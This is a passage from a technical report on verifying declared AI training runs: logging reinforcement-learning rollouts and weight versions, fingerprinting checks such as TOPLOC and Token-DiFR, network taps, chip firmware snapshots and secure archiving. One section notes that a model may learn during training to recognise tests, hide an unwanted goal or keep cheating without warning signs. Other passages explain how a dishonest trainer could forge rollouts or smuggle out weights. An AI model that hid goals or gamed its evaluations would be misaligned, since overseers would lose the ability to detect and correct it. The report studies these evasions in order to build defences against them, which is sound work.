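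These projects publish their records so that other researchers can study how models learn, and they have little reason to deceive anyone. Checkpoints like theirs would be weaker evidence if the trainer were dishonest, because the published data could contain substitute batches of the kind that Thudi and colleagues constructed, unless the developer had committed to the data before training. Researchers can still use these projects to test verification methods by replaying part of a small run and measuring how closely the result matches the published checkpoints. A commercial developer could keep the same kind of record but would not publish it, because each checkpoint contains a working copy of the model that a competitor could use or a thief could steal.

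## Logging reinforcement learning after pre-training

Much of the training after pre-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns by attempting tasks. Each attempt, called a *rollout*, may be a short answer to a mathematics problem or a long session in which the model writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. A *grader*, which can be a simple program or another model, gives each rollout a number called the *reward*. Training then makes rollouts that earned high rewards more likely.

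### Why this phase needs a different log

In reinforcement learning, the trainer can't commit to all the data before the first step, as it can in pre-training, because the model generates the data during training with weights produced by earlier steps. Tools also add unpredictable text. A search engine may return different pages tomorrow, and a test may fail because a server was slow, so an honest rerun of a rollout can differ from the original.

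A further difficulty is that a rollout's position in the training order doesn't reveal which weights generated it, because generation and training often run on separate chips and new weights take time to arrive. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with rollouts from volunteers' computers around the world. New weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the volunteers, so the rollouts came from weights at least two steps old. Such delays may be harmless for training, since delays of up to four steps did not reduce the rewards in a test on a smaller model.

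The software for generation and training can also compute different token probabilities for the same model. Jaghouar and colleagues found the probabilities from their generation software too unstable and recomputed them on the training cluster. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the rollouts use 4-bit versions of some weights, while the optimizer updates 32-bit master weights. The log therefore has to record the number format as well as the weight version.

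### From rewards to an update

GRPO, a common training method, shows which values a verifier needs. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the trainer calculates an *advantage* for each response i from its reward r(i):

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Jaghouar and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58 (arithmetic). If the trainer falsely marks a fifth response as correct, these values change to 1.48 and −0.67 (arithmetic). One false reward therefore changes every advantage in the group, so a verifier needs all 16 records to check any one advantage.

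The update also depends on each token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under slightly older ones. The trainer limits this ratio so that a few tokens can't cause a very large update. If the log includes these probabilities, a verifier can repeat the update without recomputing them and dealing with rounding differences.

When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides almost no training signal. Jaghouar and colleagues dropped such groups and kept generating rollouts until they had a full batch. The log should include the dropped rollouts, because otherwise a trainer could steer the model just by dropping genuine rollouts that show behaviour the trainer doesn't want.

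### What one record holds

The sizes below assume an average rollout of 20,000 tokens.

| Item | Use for the verifier | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the prompt in a committed task list | Check that the trainer did not pick convenient tasks | 8 bytes |
| Sampled tokens | Read and re-run the rollout | 80 kB |
| Probability of each token | Repeat the update | 80 kB |
| Sampling seed and settings | Regenerate the tokens | under 100 bytes |
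| Digest of the weight version | Identify the weights that generated the tokens | 32 bytes |
| Tool outputs | Supply the text that the model read | 100 kB |
| Reward, and whether training used the rollout | Recompute the advantages | under 10 bytes |
| Digest of the grader | Repeat the grading | 32 bytes |
| Digest of the starting environment | Restore the files that the model worked on | 32 bytes |

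If the trainer loads new weights in the middle of a rollout, the record needs a weight version for each stretch of tokens.

The trainer can still make its commitments in a fixed order:

1. Before the phase begins, it commits to the task list, the graders and a master seed.
2. It publishes the digest of each weight version before generating rollouts with it.
3. The master seed and the rollout's number determine the prompt and the random numbers for sampling.
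4. After grading, it hashes all the records, including those it will drop, into a Merkle tree and adds the root to the hash chain.
5. Only then does it compute the update.

The master seed stops the trainer from trying many seeds and keeping the responses it likes best. Jaghouar and colleagues similarly stopped volunteers from choosing easy problems by assigning problems to each volunteer's computer based on the volunteer's address, the step number and the count of earlier submissions.

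### Text is cheap and environments are not

If reinforcement learning on the reference run's model produced 500 million rollouts totaling 10 trillion tokens, then at two operations per active parameter per token, generating them would take about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7% of the computation for pre-training. All quantities in the next table are assumed, and the prices use the August 2026 figure of $41 per terabyte for one copy on bare disks.

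| What the trainer keeps | Assumption | Volume (arithmetic) | Disks (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and probabilities | 8 bytes per token | 80 TB | $3,000 |
| Tool outputs | 100 kB per rollout | 50 TB | $2,000 |
| Separate environment image for every rollout | 1 GB each | 500 PB | $20 million |
| Each distinct image once | 100,000 images of 1 GB | 100 TB | $4,000 |
| Files that each rollout changed | 10 MB per rollout | 5 PB | $200,000 |
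| Memory of the running programs | 2 GB per rollout | 1 EB | $41 million |

The text of all the rollouts takes up less space than the pre-training data, and about as much as five or six full checkpoints. An *environment image* is a copy of the operating system, programs and files that the model starts with. Storing one for every rollout would take up thousands of times as much space as the text, but many rollouts start from the same image. DeepSeek's system for running these environments shares read-only base images. For some types of environment, it writes a rollout's changes to a separate layer, so a snapshot needs to contain only those changes.

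A snapshot of the files doesn't include running programs, such as a database the model has started. *Belayer* (2026) describes a system that saves both, so that after a failure a rollout can resume in an environment that matches its text so far. The system shortens recovery and adds little overhead when nothing fails. For recovery, the trainer can delete each snapshot once the rollout ends, but keeping the memory of every rollout would cost about a fifth as much as the reference run.

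A smaller record would contain the starting image, every command and a digest of the changed files after each command. With 50 commands per rollout, the digests would total 800 GB (arithmetic). A verifier could then rerun the commands and compare the digests, at least for those that don't depend on the clock, the network or chance. The trainer could keep full snapshots for a small random sample of the other commands.

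### What developers already log

Developers already record much of this so that they can resume interrupted rollouts. DeepSeek's cluster can stop any job at any time to make room for a more urgent one, so its generation software logs each new token immediately. During a planned interruption, the software also saves the values the model has computed for the earlier tokens. If a hardware fault destroys these values, the software recomputes them from the logged tokens and continues from the same place.

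Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would teach the model to write shorter responses, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption and would be overrepresented in training. A verifier would therefore want to know about restarts.

DeepSeek's environments have their own log of every command and its result, in order. When an interrupted job resumes, the system returns the logged results of earlier commands instead of running them again. This saves time and prevents errors from repetition, such as adding the same line to a file twice. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the log also makes it possible to trace each change and reproduce any past session. A session rebuilt from stored results shows what the model saw, but it is not independent evidence that the commands gave those results.

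Few reinforcement learning runs have published data volumes. In each round, Jaghouar and colleagues generated 4,096 rollouts for training and made eight updates. At 8 bytes per token and a maximum length of about 32,000 tokens, this works out to at most 1.1 GB of text per round, while the weights sent out each round took up 62 GB. The volunteers' software checked every download against a SHA-256 digest from the training cluster, so each weight version already had the kind of digest a transcript needs. But the relay servers kept only the latest five versions, so a verifier arriving a week later would need another source for the older weights.

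### Recording every weight version

A verifier needs the weights to check which version generated a rollout. If reinforcement learning on the reference run's model takes 10,000 steps (an assumption), 16-bit copies of every version would take up 40 PB, which would cost $1.6 million in bare disks (arithmetic). The trainer can avoid most of this cost by storing only the changes, because few of the 16-bit weights change in any one step.

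Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights changed at each update in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On average, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same, and more than 98% did at every step. Almost every weight had a non-zero gradient, but most updates were too small to change the weight after rounding. A weight in the usual 16-bit training format changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size. With the learning rate in these tests, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. By these figures, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit copy changes.

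The trainer can therefore store a *patch* with the positions and new values of the weights that changed. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests with 7-billion-parameter models, patches averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full weights, and restored each new version exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a similar method and reports about 100 times less communication. Both methods are meant for sending weights to the chips that generate rollouts, so a trainer who uses one already produces the patches and only has to keep them.

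At the same ratio, a patch for the reference run's model would be about 31 GB, and 10,000 patches would take up 310 TB (arithmetic). Saving a full 16-bit copy every 100 steps, so that the verifier never has to apply more than 99 patches, would bring the total to about 710 TB, which would cost less than $30,000 in bare disks (arithmetic).

The ratio depends mainly on the learning rate and may not hold for a model 300 times as large. Miahi and Belilovsky note that optimizers other than Adam may behave differently. A patched version, like any 16-bit copy, is enough to test the model but not to repeat an update.

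### Checking that the model wrote the text

The log is weak evidence if the trainer could have written the rollouts by hand or taken them from another model. Regenerating a text and comparing it word for word is a poor test, because rounding can change the output even when the model always chooses the most likely token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times this way and produced 80 different texts. Two kinds of check tolerate such differences.

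TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a fingerprint of the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values least. It then stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through these values at their positions, which takes less space than storing the values and positions separately. Each fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The verifier runs the finished text through the model, calculates the same values and accepts small differences. Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models with about 8 to 10 billion parameters and report no false alarms and no missed changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision. Jaghouar and colleagues used TOPLOC to check their volunteers' rollouts, and it slowed generation by only about 1%.

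Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds miss smaller deviations, such as weights rounded to fewer bits. They also point out that a fingerprint can't prove the model chose the words, because a trainer could write any text, run it through the declared model and record a perfect fingerprint. This matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where a dishonest trainer may want to insert its own text. Jaghouar and colleagues added tests for unlikely endings and for the typical pattern of text from a smaller model, but these tests only catch particular kinds of cheating.

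Token-DiFR, one of Karvonen and colleagues' two methods, checks the choice itself. Many programs choose each token by adding random noise to the model's score for every possible token and taking the highest total. The noise comes from the sampling seed, so a verifier with the seed can calculate the same totals. If the verifier's choice v differs from the logged token c, the size of the disagreement is

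δ = (score(v) + T · noise(v)) − (score(c) + T · noise(c))

The temperature T controls how much the noise matters. Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model or seed produces larger or more frequent ones. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The only data the method needs are the tokens, seed and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Activation-DiFR, stores a fingerprint like TOPLOC's but compresses the internal values by multiplying them by a random matrix. The table compares all three methods.

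| Method | Extra bytes per token | Extra log for 10 trillion tokens (arithmetic) | Tokens needed to detect 4-bit weights | Checks how the tokens were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 0 | none | about 300 | yes |
| Activation-DiFR | under 1 in easy cases, 7.25 in the hardest | under 10 TB to 73 TB | 2 to 4 | no |
| TOPLOC | about 8 as published, 32 in the hardest case | 81 TB to 320 TB | a few, with a trained classifier | no |

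Token-DiFR is the natural first choice for reinforcement learning, since the trainer has to log the seed anyway. Its tests covered models of up to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a mixture-of-experts model like the reference run's, it detected a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 within a few thousand tokens when the trainer and verifier used the same hardware and software, but it failed to detect the change when the verifier allowed for different types of GPU. A careful trainer might also use some of the allowed mismatches to steer the text, since up to 400 tokens in a rollout of 20,000 could differ without exceeding the honest mismatch rate (arithmetic).

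With fully deterministic software on identical chips, the verifier can require an exact match. The trainer could then delete the generated text and keep only the inputs, because the verifier could reproduce the text from those inputs, the seed and a frozen copy of the model and code. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a million input tokens take up about 2 MB (arithmetic). In reinforcement learning the model changes during the run, so the verifier also needs the right patches, and every tool response counts as input.

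The text is worth keeping. Its 10 trillion tokens take up 40 TB, or less than $2,000 of disks (arithmetic), and having them lets the verifier process all the tokens of a rollout at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as efficient as generating them one by one.

### Checking rewards and tools

A verifier can recompute a reward if the grader is an ordinary program. Jaghouar and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted 0.0003 for each token the response was over or under a target length stated in the prompt. A correct response that is 1,000 tokens too long should therefore have a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. For programming tasks, the verifier also needs the unit tests and the environment in which they ran.

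Grading by a model takes more logging. For tasks without a simple test, DeepSeek had the model itself judge responses against written criteria, while also training it to judge better. Because the grader changes during the run, each judgement needs a record much like a rollout's, with its own weight version and seed. If judgements average 2,000 tokens, 500 million of them add 8 TB (arithmetic). The verifier can confirm that the declared grader gave a particular reward, but this doesn't show that the reward was sensible. To confirm that the reward entered the update as logged, the verifier has to replay the update from a full checkpoint.

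When the model uses live tools, the log contains only what the trainer recorded. The verifier can check that the model's next tokens follow from a logged web page, but not that the website sent that page. A trainer could alter the page, or repeat the request until it got a useful answer. A tool provider could sign its responses, and traffic records from an independent device could show when and how much data arrived. Running tools offline, for example with a stored collection of web pages, avoids the problem but limits which tasks the model can practise.

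### Branches, abandoned runs and distillation

Developers often try several versions of a run and continue with the best, so a complete log of the last run can omit most of what shaped the model. Over two weeks, for example, Jaghouar and colleagues ran two main experiments with different target lengths. They chose many of their settings after smaller test runs, some of which collapsed.

*DeepSeek-V4* provides a clearer example. The developers first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, using reinforcement learning for each. They then combined more than ten of these *teachers* into one *student* by *distillation*. The student writes its own text, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the teachers by reducing

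L = Σ w(i) · D(student ‖ teacher i)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and w(i) is the weight given to teacher i. This final stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of the previous model, so its log would contain no task rewards. A verifier who wants to know which behaviour the developers rewarded has to follow the record back to the teachers.

Logging the teachers' outputs in full would take 256 kB per token of student text, since each of 128,000 possible tokens needs a 16-bit probability. That comes to 256 PB for a trillion tokens (arithmetic). The trainer can instead keep the student's text and the teachers' weights, from which a verifier can recompute any sample of the outputs. For ten teachers of the reference run's size, the 16-bit weights take up 40 TB (arithmetic).

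The transcript should include a family tree of runs. Each entry should give the digests of the models the run started from (one for a branch, several for a distilled or merged model), the reason for the run, its dates and chip-hours, and its outcome. The entries take up almost no space, but keeping the final 16-bit weights of 100 abandoned branches would add 400 TB, or about $16,000 in bare disks (arithmetic).

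*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a related rule as a possible safeguard against forged records, requiring any model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. It also warns of forgeries that join segments of different runs and present them as one. A chain of state digests exposes such joins because each segment has to begin with the exact state in which the previous one ended. The chain can't show that the family tree is complete, so to check that, the verifier has to compare the declared chip-hours with the total that the trainer's chips could have provided.

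### Third-party assessment of post-training

Outside evaluators usually test the finished model. If the model learned during training to recognise tests or hide an unwanted goal, these tests may miss behaviour that an earlier checkpoint might have shown more openly. Rollouts can also show whether training rewarded that behaviour, which tests on the finished model can't establish.

The developer's reactions during training are another reason to look at the whole process. When a model starts to cheat on its tasks, the developer may go back to an earlier checkpoint, repair the grader or add examples of better behaviour. Each reaction can be reasonable, but after many rounds the developer may have selected a model that still cheats but no longer shows the warning signs. A log of only the surviving branch would not reveal this, so an assessor needs a dated list of these decisions, including what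 the developer saw before each one.

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Competitors could use large numbers of rollouts to train their own models, and even a few sentences about a training method may be valuable to them. A developer could begin by running the assessor's tests on its intermediate checkpoints, or by applying the assessor's grading instructions to the rollouts and returning only the scores. The assessor could then try a full inspection on a short stretch of an older run, between two checkpoints that behave differently, which would be less sensitive. Much of this work can happen during training, so it need not delay a release.

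The case is still largely theoretical. Nobody knows whether a hidden goal would be easier to find during training than afterwards, and outsiders can't develop reliable ways to look for one without access that developers hesitate to give. The developer also understands its own training system far better than an assessor does.

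## Recording network traffic as independent evidence

The trainer produces every record described so far, and even a consistent transcript can leave out a second run or describe a run that never took place.

A trainer could carry out an undeclared run in the same data centre as the declared one. The reference run takes about 3.5 million chip-days. If the trainer overstates this by 10%, for instance by understating its chips' speed, it has 350,000 chip-days to spare, which works out to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is slightly above the EU AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give as around 10²⁵.

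Independent recordings let others check the transcript against what the machines did. They can cover traffic between the data centre and the outside world, traffic between the servers, or the contents of the chips. The external traffic is the easiest to record but reveals the least about training.

### Links to the outside

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would work like this:

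1. A gateway removes the encryption that protects traffic on the internet.
2. The device sits between the gateway and the servers, where it hashes the contents of packets in both directions.
3. It sends only the digests to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
4. The verifier later picks some digests. For each one, the trainer supplies the original data to a trusted facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same digest.

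A passive splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre, so the trainer and the verifier can read the same signal with their own equipment, and neither has to trust the other's processors. The trainer can confirm that only digests reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody changed them on the way.

The paper estimates the storage for a data centre that answers users' requests, which sends out far more data than one that only trains. It assumes 100,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens per second. Every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, for a total of 40 GB per second. Over a year this gives:

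- 1,260 PB of content, which the trainer keeps
- 200 PB of digests, at 32 bytes per packet, which the verifier keeps

Disks to store the content would cost about 22.5 million euros at the paper's early-2026 price, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The digests would add 3.6 million euros (arithmetic). At August 2026 prices, the disks for the content alone would cost about $52 million (arithmetic).

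These figures are a deliberate upper bound. If the trainer can rebuild the formatting exactly, it needs to store only the tokens, which take 25 PB at 4 bytes each (arithmetic). Hashing 100 packets together cuts the digests to 2 PB (arithmetic). Larger groups require more computation per check, because the trainer has to reproduce the whole group. With only one digest per month, the trainer would have to repeat a month of work for each check.

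The trainer also needs an index that shows which answers went into which digest. Suppose each digest covers 150 packets and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first digest then covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next digest starts with the remaining 40.

Grouping packets also protects the trainer's secrets. If the formatting is predictable, a packet with one token has only about 200,000 possible contents, few enough for the verifier to guess. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing a larger group of packets together, such as 100.

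Ordinary hardware is fast enough for the hashing. A small circuit for SHA-3, a newer standard than SHA-256, processes about 34 gigabits per second on an older programmable chip. According to the paper, twelve such circuits would handle about 410 gigabits per second and take up 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. That is enough for the traffic in the storage estimate, which works out to 320 gigabits per second. Stock exchanges already use comparable equipment to record trades, and Deutsche Börse has dozens of these devices.

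When their paper appeared in June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had simulated part of their device in software, at about 39 megabits per second, but had not built it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The problem of hidden channels, through which a trainer might still get some information past the device, is only partly solved.

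For the reference run, this kind of record would be tiny. The 200 TB of training data would enter at an average of 23 MB per second. The trainer keeps that data anyway, and the digests would take up about 43 GB if each covered 100 full-size packets (arithmetic). A second model of the same size would have 4 TB of 16-bit weights, which the trainer would have to explain if they left the data centre. If the second model stayed inside and answered outside requests, its answers would also fail the check. The device would not reveal a run whose results stayed inside.

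### Links between servers

During training, servers exchange gradients, weights and intermediate values at every step. A record of this traffic is much closer to the computation, but the volume is enormous. Suppose each of the 35,000 chips has its own network link of 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, per second. At full capacity, the links carry

35,000 × 50 GB/s = 1.75 PB/s (arithmetic),

which adds up to about 15 zettabytes over 100 days (arithmetic). A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Storing this much would take more than 20 times the data-centre storage that Seagate shipped in its fiscal year 2026 (arithmetic).

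Real traffic would be lower than the maximum. As a rough example, suppose the cluster trains 35 copies of the model in parallel, each on 1,000 chips, and combines their gradients after every step. With a common method, each copy sends about twice the size of its gradients, or 8 TB at 16 bits per value. That comes to 280 TB per step, or 16 TB per second, about 1% of the maximum (arithmetic). Traffic within each copy adds to this, and a mixture-of-experts model produces a lot of it by sending tokens between servers to reach their experts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the total for a modern cluster at several hundred gigabytes per second, which seems too low for a cluster of this size because about ten of these links could carry it. The gradient traffic alone would fill 140 EB over the run, and bare disks to store it would cost nearly $6 billion (arithmetic).

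A witness can therefore hash this traffic or keep a sample of it, but can't store it all. With one Merkle root per link per step, the digests take up only 560 GB over the run (arithmetic). The hashing equipment costs more than storing the digests. One $4,000 programmable chip on every link would come to $140 million, or $20 million if each chip could serve seven links, before optics, memory and installation (arithmetic). Later runs could reuse the equipment. For comparison, 35,000 H100s at $30,000 each cost about $1 billion (arithmetic).

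Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe two kinds of device. One is a passive *network tap*, which belongs to the verifier and copies the traffic on a link for hashing. Taps are on sale, but nobody has yet produced an open design that hashes 400 gigabits per second with circuits that others can formally check. The other is a programmable network card in the trainer's own server, running signed software that hashes the traffic and reports the digests. A trainer could introduce this sooner, but the verifier would have to trust the card's manufacturer and its software. Speed is also a constraint, since Nvidia's BlueField-3 hashes about 10 GB per second, a fifth of the 50 GB per second that a 400-gigabit link can carry.

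Storing samples is cheaper. Keeping one byte in a million would take at most 15 PB, or about $620,000 of bare disks (arithmetic). But unlike digests, samples contain pieces of the trainer's data and weights, so the trainer would want them kept somewhere that it, too, can guard.

Some checks need only a count of the transfers. The servers combine their gradients at every step, so a device that counts these exchanges also counts the steps. If the trainer declared 500,000 steps and the device counted 600,000, the trainer would have to explain the difference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a model with more layers than declared would also cause more traffic.

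For chips that the trainer says are only answering users, the verifier could limit the traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second, the group sends out about 1 MB per second. Sending one set of the reference run's gradients at that speed would take 45 days (arithmetic). Training methods that need less communication make this limit less effective, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such methods among the main difficulties for verification.

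### Matching packets to the training record

Nobody stores the internal traffic, so before a verifier can check a digest of it, the trainer has to regenerate exactly the same bytes by repeating the step with deterministic software. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues computed sums across two servers and got identical results at every size they tested, from 32 MB to 1 GB, without special settings.

Reproducing a run's numbers isn't enough to reproduce its network traffic, because the same numbers can be sent in different ways. Nvidia's communication library NCCL cuts each tensor into pieces and determines how they are sent. The order of the bytes depends on settings such as the buffer size and the number of threads, and NCCL has no stable public format for it.

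Many of the pieces are also partial sums. Suppose three servers compute gradients of 1, 2 and 4 for the same weight. The first sends 1 to the second, which adds its own value and sends 3 to the third, which adds its own and gets the total, 7. The update uses only the 7, so a transcript that records the combined gradient contains neither the 1 nor the 3. The packets carry sequence numbers and checksums too, which the tap has to remove before hashing because they can differ between repetitions.

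Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this mapping from tensors to packets the central open engineering problem of the network record. They see three possible solutions:

- Developers could maintain a version of NCCL with a fixed, documented format and update it whenever Nvidia changes the original.
- A small audited program could sit between NCCL and the network card and write a standard copy of each outgoing message for the witness to hash. This uses some extra memory bandwidth but doesn't depend on how NCCL works internally.
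- Nvidia could add a verifiable mode to NCCL, which would spare everyone else the maintenance.

The paper treats all three as equally secure. The second may need an extra check, though, because the copy comes from the trainer's own machine and could differ from the message sent over the link.

Mixture-of-experts models make the mapping harder because each token's route through the experts determines which servers its data goes to, and these routes change from batch to batch.

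Samples tolerate small differences between the original run and a replay better than digests do, because a verifier with a packet's actual contents can look for approximately matching values in the replay.

### Inside the server and on the chip

Chips in the same server exchange data over separate, faster links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Taps and network cards don't capture this traffic, so the record would lack the partial results that chips exchange when they split a layer's computation.

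According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a tap at this level would have to handle data on the order of a terabyte per second. Nvidia's links are proprietary, and the chip shares a package with its memory, so adding a tap would require redesigning the hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest hashing the data in a protected part of the GPU, but the security features of current GPUs lack the needed access and speed.

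This gap matters more for confirming that a declared step was computed correctly than for finding a second large run. A server with eight chips has about 0.02% of the reference run's capacity (arithmetic), so a second large run has to use many servers and will show up on the network.

Shavit proposed in 2023 to record the weights on the chips themselves. The chip's *firmware*, its built-in low-level software, would do the following:

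1. At a random moment, it briefly pauses the chip.
2. It copies the part of the weights in the chip's memory to storage that the trainer controls.
3. It hashes the copy and keeps the digest in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the digest, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for a reply before the chip continues.

The verifier later inspects some of the chips and reads their digests. For each digest, the trainer has to provide the matching weights and a transcript of a run that produces them. A trainer with an undeclared run would have no declared transcript to match the digests from that run. The snapshots have to come at random moments, because a trainer who knew the timing in advance could load different weights just before each one.

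Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days. The reference run would then produce 350,000 snapshots, or one every 25 seconds somewhere in the cluster (arithmetic). The digests would take up 11 MB and the copies at most 240 TB, assuming each copy contains the chip's whole 686 MB shard (arithmetic). If the entire cluster had to wait 0.04 seconds for each snapshot, the run would lose about four hours, worth roughly $320,000 (arithmetic). Shavit estimates that inspecting only about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of this size if the owner has 100,000 chips.

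The firmware has to know where in memory the weights are. Shavit suggests logging the regions that the trainer names, together with the compiled code, so that the verifier can later check that the trainer named the right ones. The firmware also can't easily distinguish training from other work on the same chips, such as climate models. Shavit therefore expects that some chips will have to be exempt at first, and the guarantee would then cover only the others.

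### What each side has to trust

Firmware on the trainer's chips is only a partly independent source of evidence. Shavit points out that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to look for signs of tampering. A government might also suspect that a rival's chipmaker had designed the firmware so that the logging could be bypassed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more sceptical of security features on chips. It cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. These problems are the main argument for separate devices, which engineers can keep simple and add to existing clusters. Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise in which a secure processor next to the AI chip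 takes the snapshots, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years.

The trainer may worry that a separate tap contains hidden functions for spying or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that all parties use the same simple, open design, and that the trainer scan the devices, take apart a random sample, and physically limit what the devices can send. The verifier may worry that the trainer has altered the taps, and would rely on its own suppliers, sealed enclosures and inspections.

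Network taps are one of six layers of verification in that report, alongside security features on chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The taps would record random samples of the traffic, including the low-level programs that run on the chips. The verifier would re-run some of these programs on secured hardware, then try to establish that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. The report describes this last step as an unsolved problem. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the trainer shares the keys. Taps between servers rather than chips would capture less, so according to the report their main use would probably be to support partial re-running.

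Power measurements reveal less about the trainer's secrets than network recordings do. If the chips drew more power than the declared work should have needed, something else may have been running. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a regular pulse in a facility's power draw, between 0.3 and 1.7 times per second, which is caused by training but not by answering users. The reference run's steps take 17.3 seconds, so one pulse per step would be about 0.06 per second, far too slow for this search, although shorter cycles within a step might still show. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures closer to the chip, using the current supplied to an Nvidia H200.

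| Witness | What the trainer has to trust | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing device on outside links | Digests can't be guessed | No other connection leaves the building |
| Verifier's tap between servers | The tap has no hidden functions | The seals on the tap are intact |
| Trainer's own network card | The reporting software leaks nothing | The card's maker, software and keys |
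| Firmware on the chip | The firmware leaks no weights | The chipmaker, and inspections for tampering |
| Power sensors | Power readings reveal little | The sensors, and the estimate of expected power |

All of this evidence covers only chips the verifier knows about. To rule out a run in a secret data centre, the verifier also has to know how many chips the trainer owns and where they are. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

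## Keeping and moving the transcript securely

A verifier may need a transcript years after the run, for example because a deployed model has caused harm or a former employee disputes the trainer's account. The verifier would therefore want the trainer to keep many checkpoints for a long time. But every checkpoint contains a working copy of the model, so storing more of them gives thieves more to steal.

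With a checkpoint every 100 steps and two copies of each, the reference run leaves 10,000 copies of the model in storage (arithmetic). Checkpoints from the first days perform poorly, but those from the last days are probably almost as good as the finished pre-trained model. All of them are saved before developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also contain the optimizer values, so a thief could continue the training. A whole checkpoint fits on one 30 TB disk, which someone could carry out of the building in a bag.

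### Security guidance for model weights

Developers often describe the security of their weights using five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Roughly, level 3 should withstand criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 should withstand the most capable states. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template for developers' safety policies, sets level 3 as the minimum. Belfield (2025) writes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that level 5 is hard to reach because it requires more vetting of staff and tighter limits on access to hardware and software.

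The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also covers theft. Under Commitment 6, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), signatories protect their models "along the entire lifecycle" and state which attackers their security should withstand. This part of the code applies only to models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

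An archive needs the same protection as the copy in use, because a thief will target whichever is easier to reach. It is easier to protect in one respect, because it rarely has to send data out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second hidden in its answers to users, even if a verifier replays them, which is enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. An archive that answers only occasional checks could be limited to sending 10 kB per second. At that rate, sending out the reference run's 4 TB of 16-bit weights would take almost 13 years (arithmetic). Larger transfers would need a separate link that the trainer opens only when both sides agree.

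### Who holds the data

The simplest arrangement is for the trainer to hold everything and the verifier to hold only digests. Cankaya and colleagues use it for network records, which the trainer keeps for as long as the agreement requires. No additional party can leak the data, but the trainer can lose them, by accident or on purpose. An agreement therefore needs a rule for missing checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Applying this to missing checkpoints would give the trainer little reason to lose them deliberately, but it would be harsh on an honest trainer whose disks failed and who had no second copy.

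A third party, such as a specialised storage company, could hold that copy in encrypted form without the key, so it couldn't read the checkpoints. The trainer couldn't delete them on its own. The trainer and verifier could also guard an archive together, for instance in a room at the trainer's site that opens only with both of their keys.

Some training data, such as medical records, are too sensitive even for the trainer to keep. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several options for sensitive data, including having the data's owners keep their own logs and supply them on request. In a training run, a hospital could keep its records while the trainer keeps their digests. This works only if the hospital still has the records in exactly the same form when the verifier asks for them.

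### Encryption and split keys

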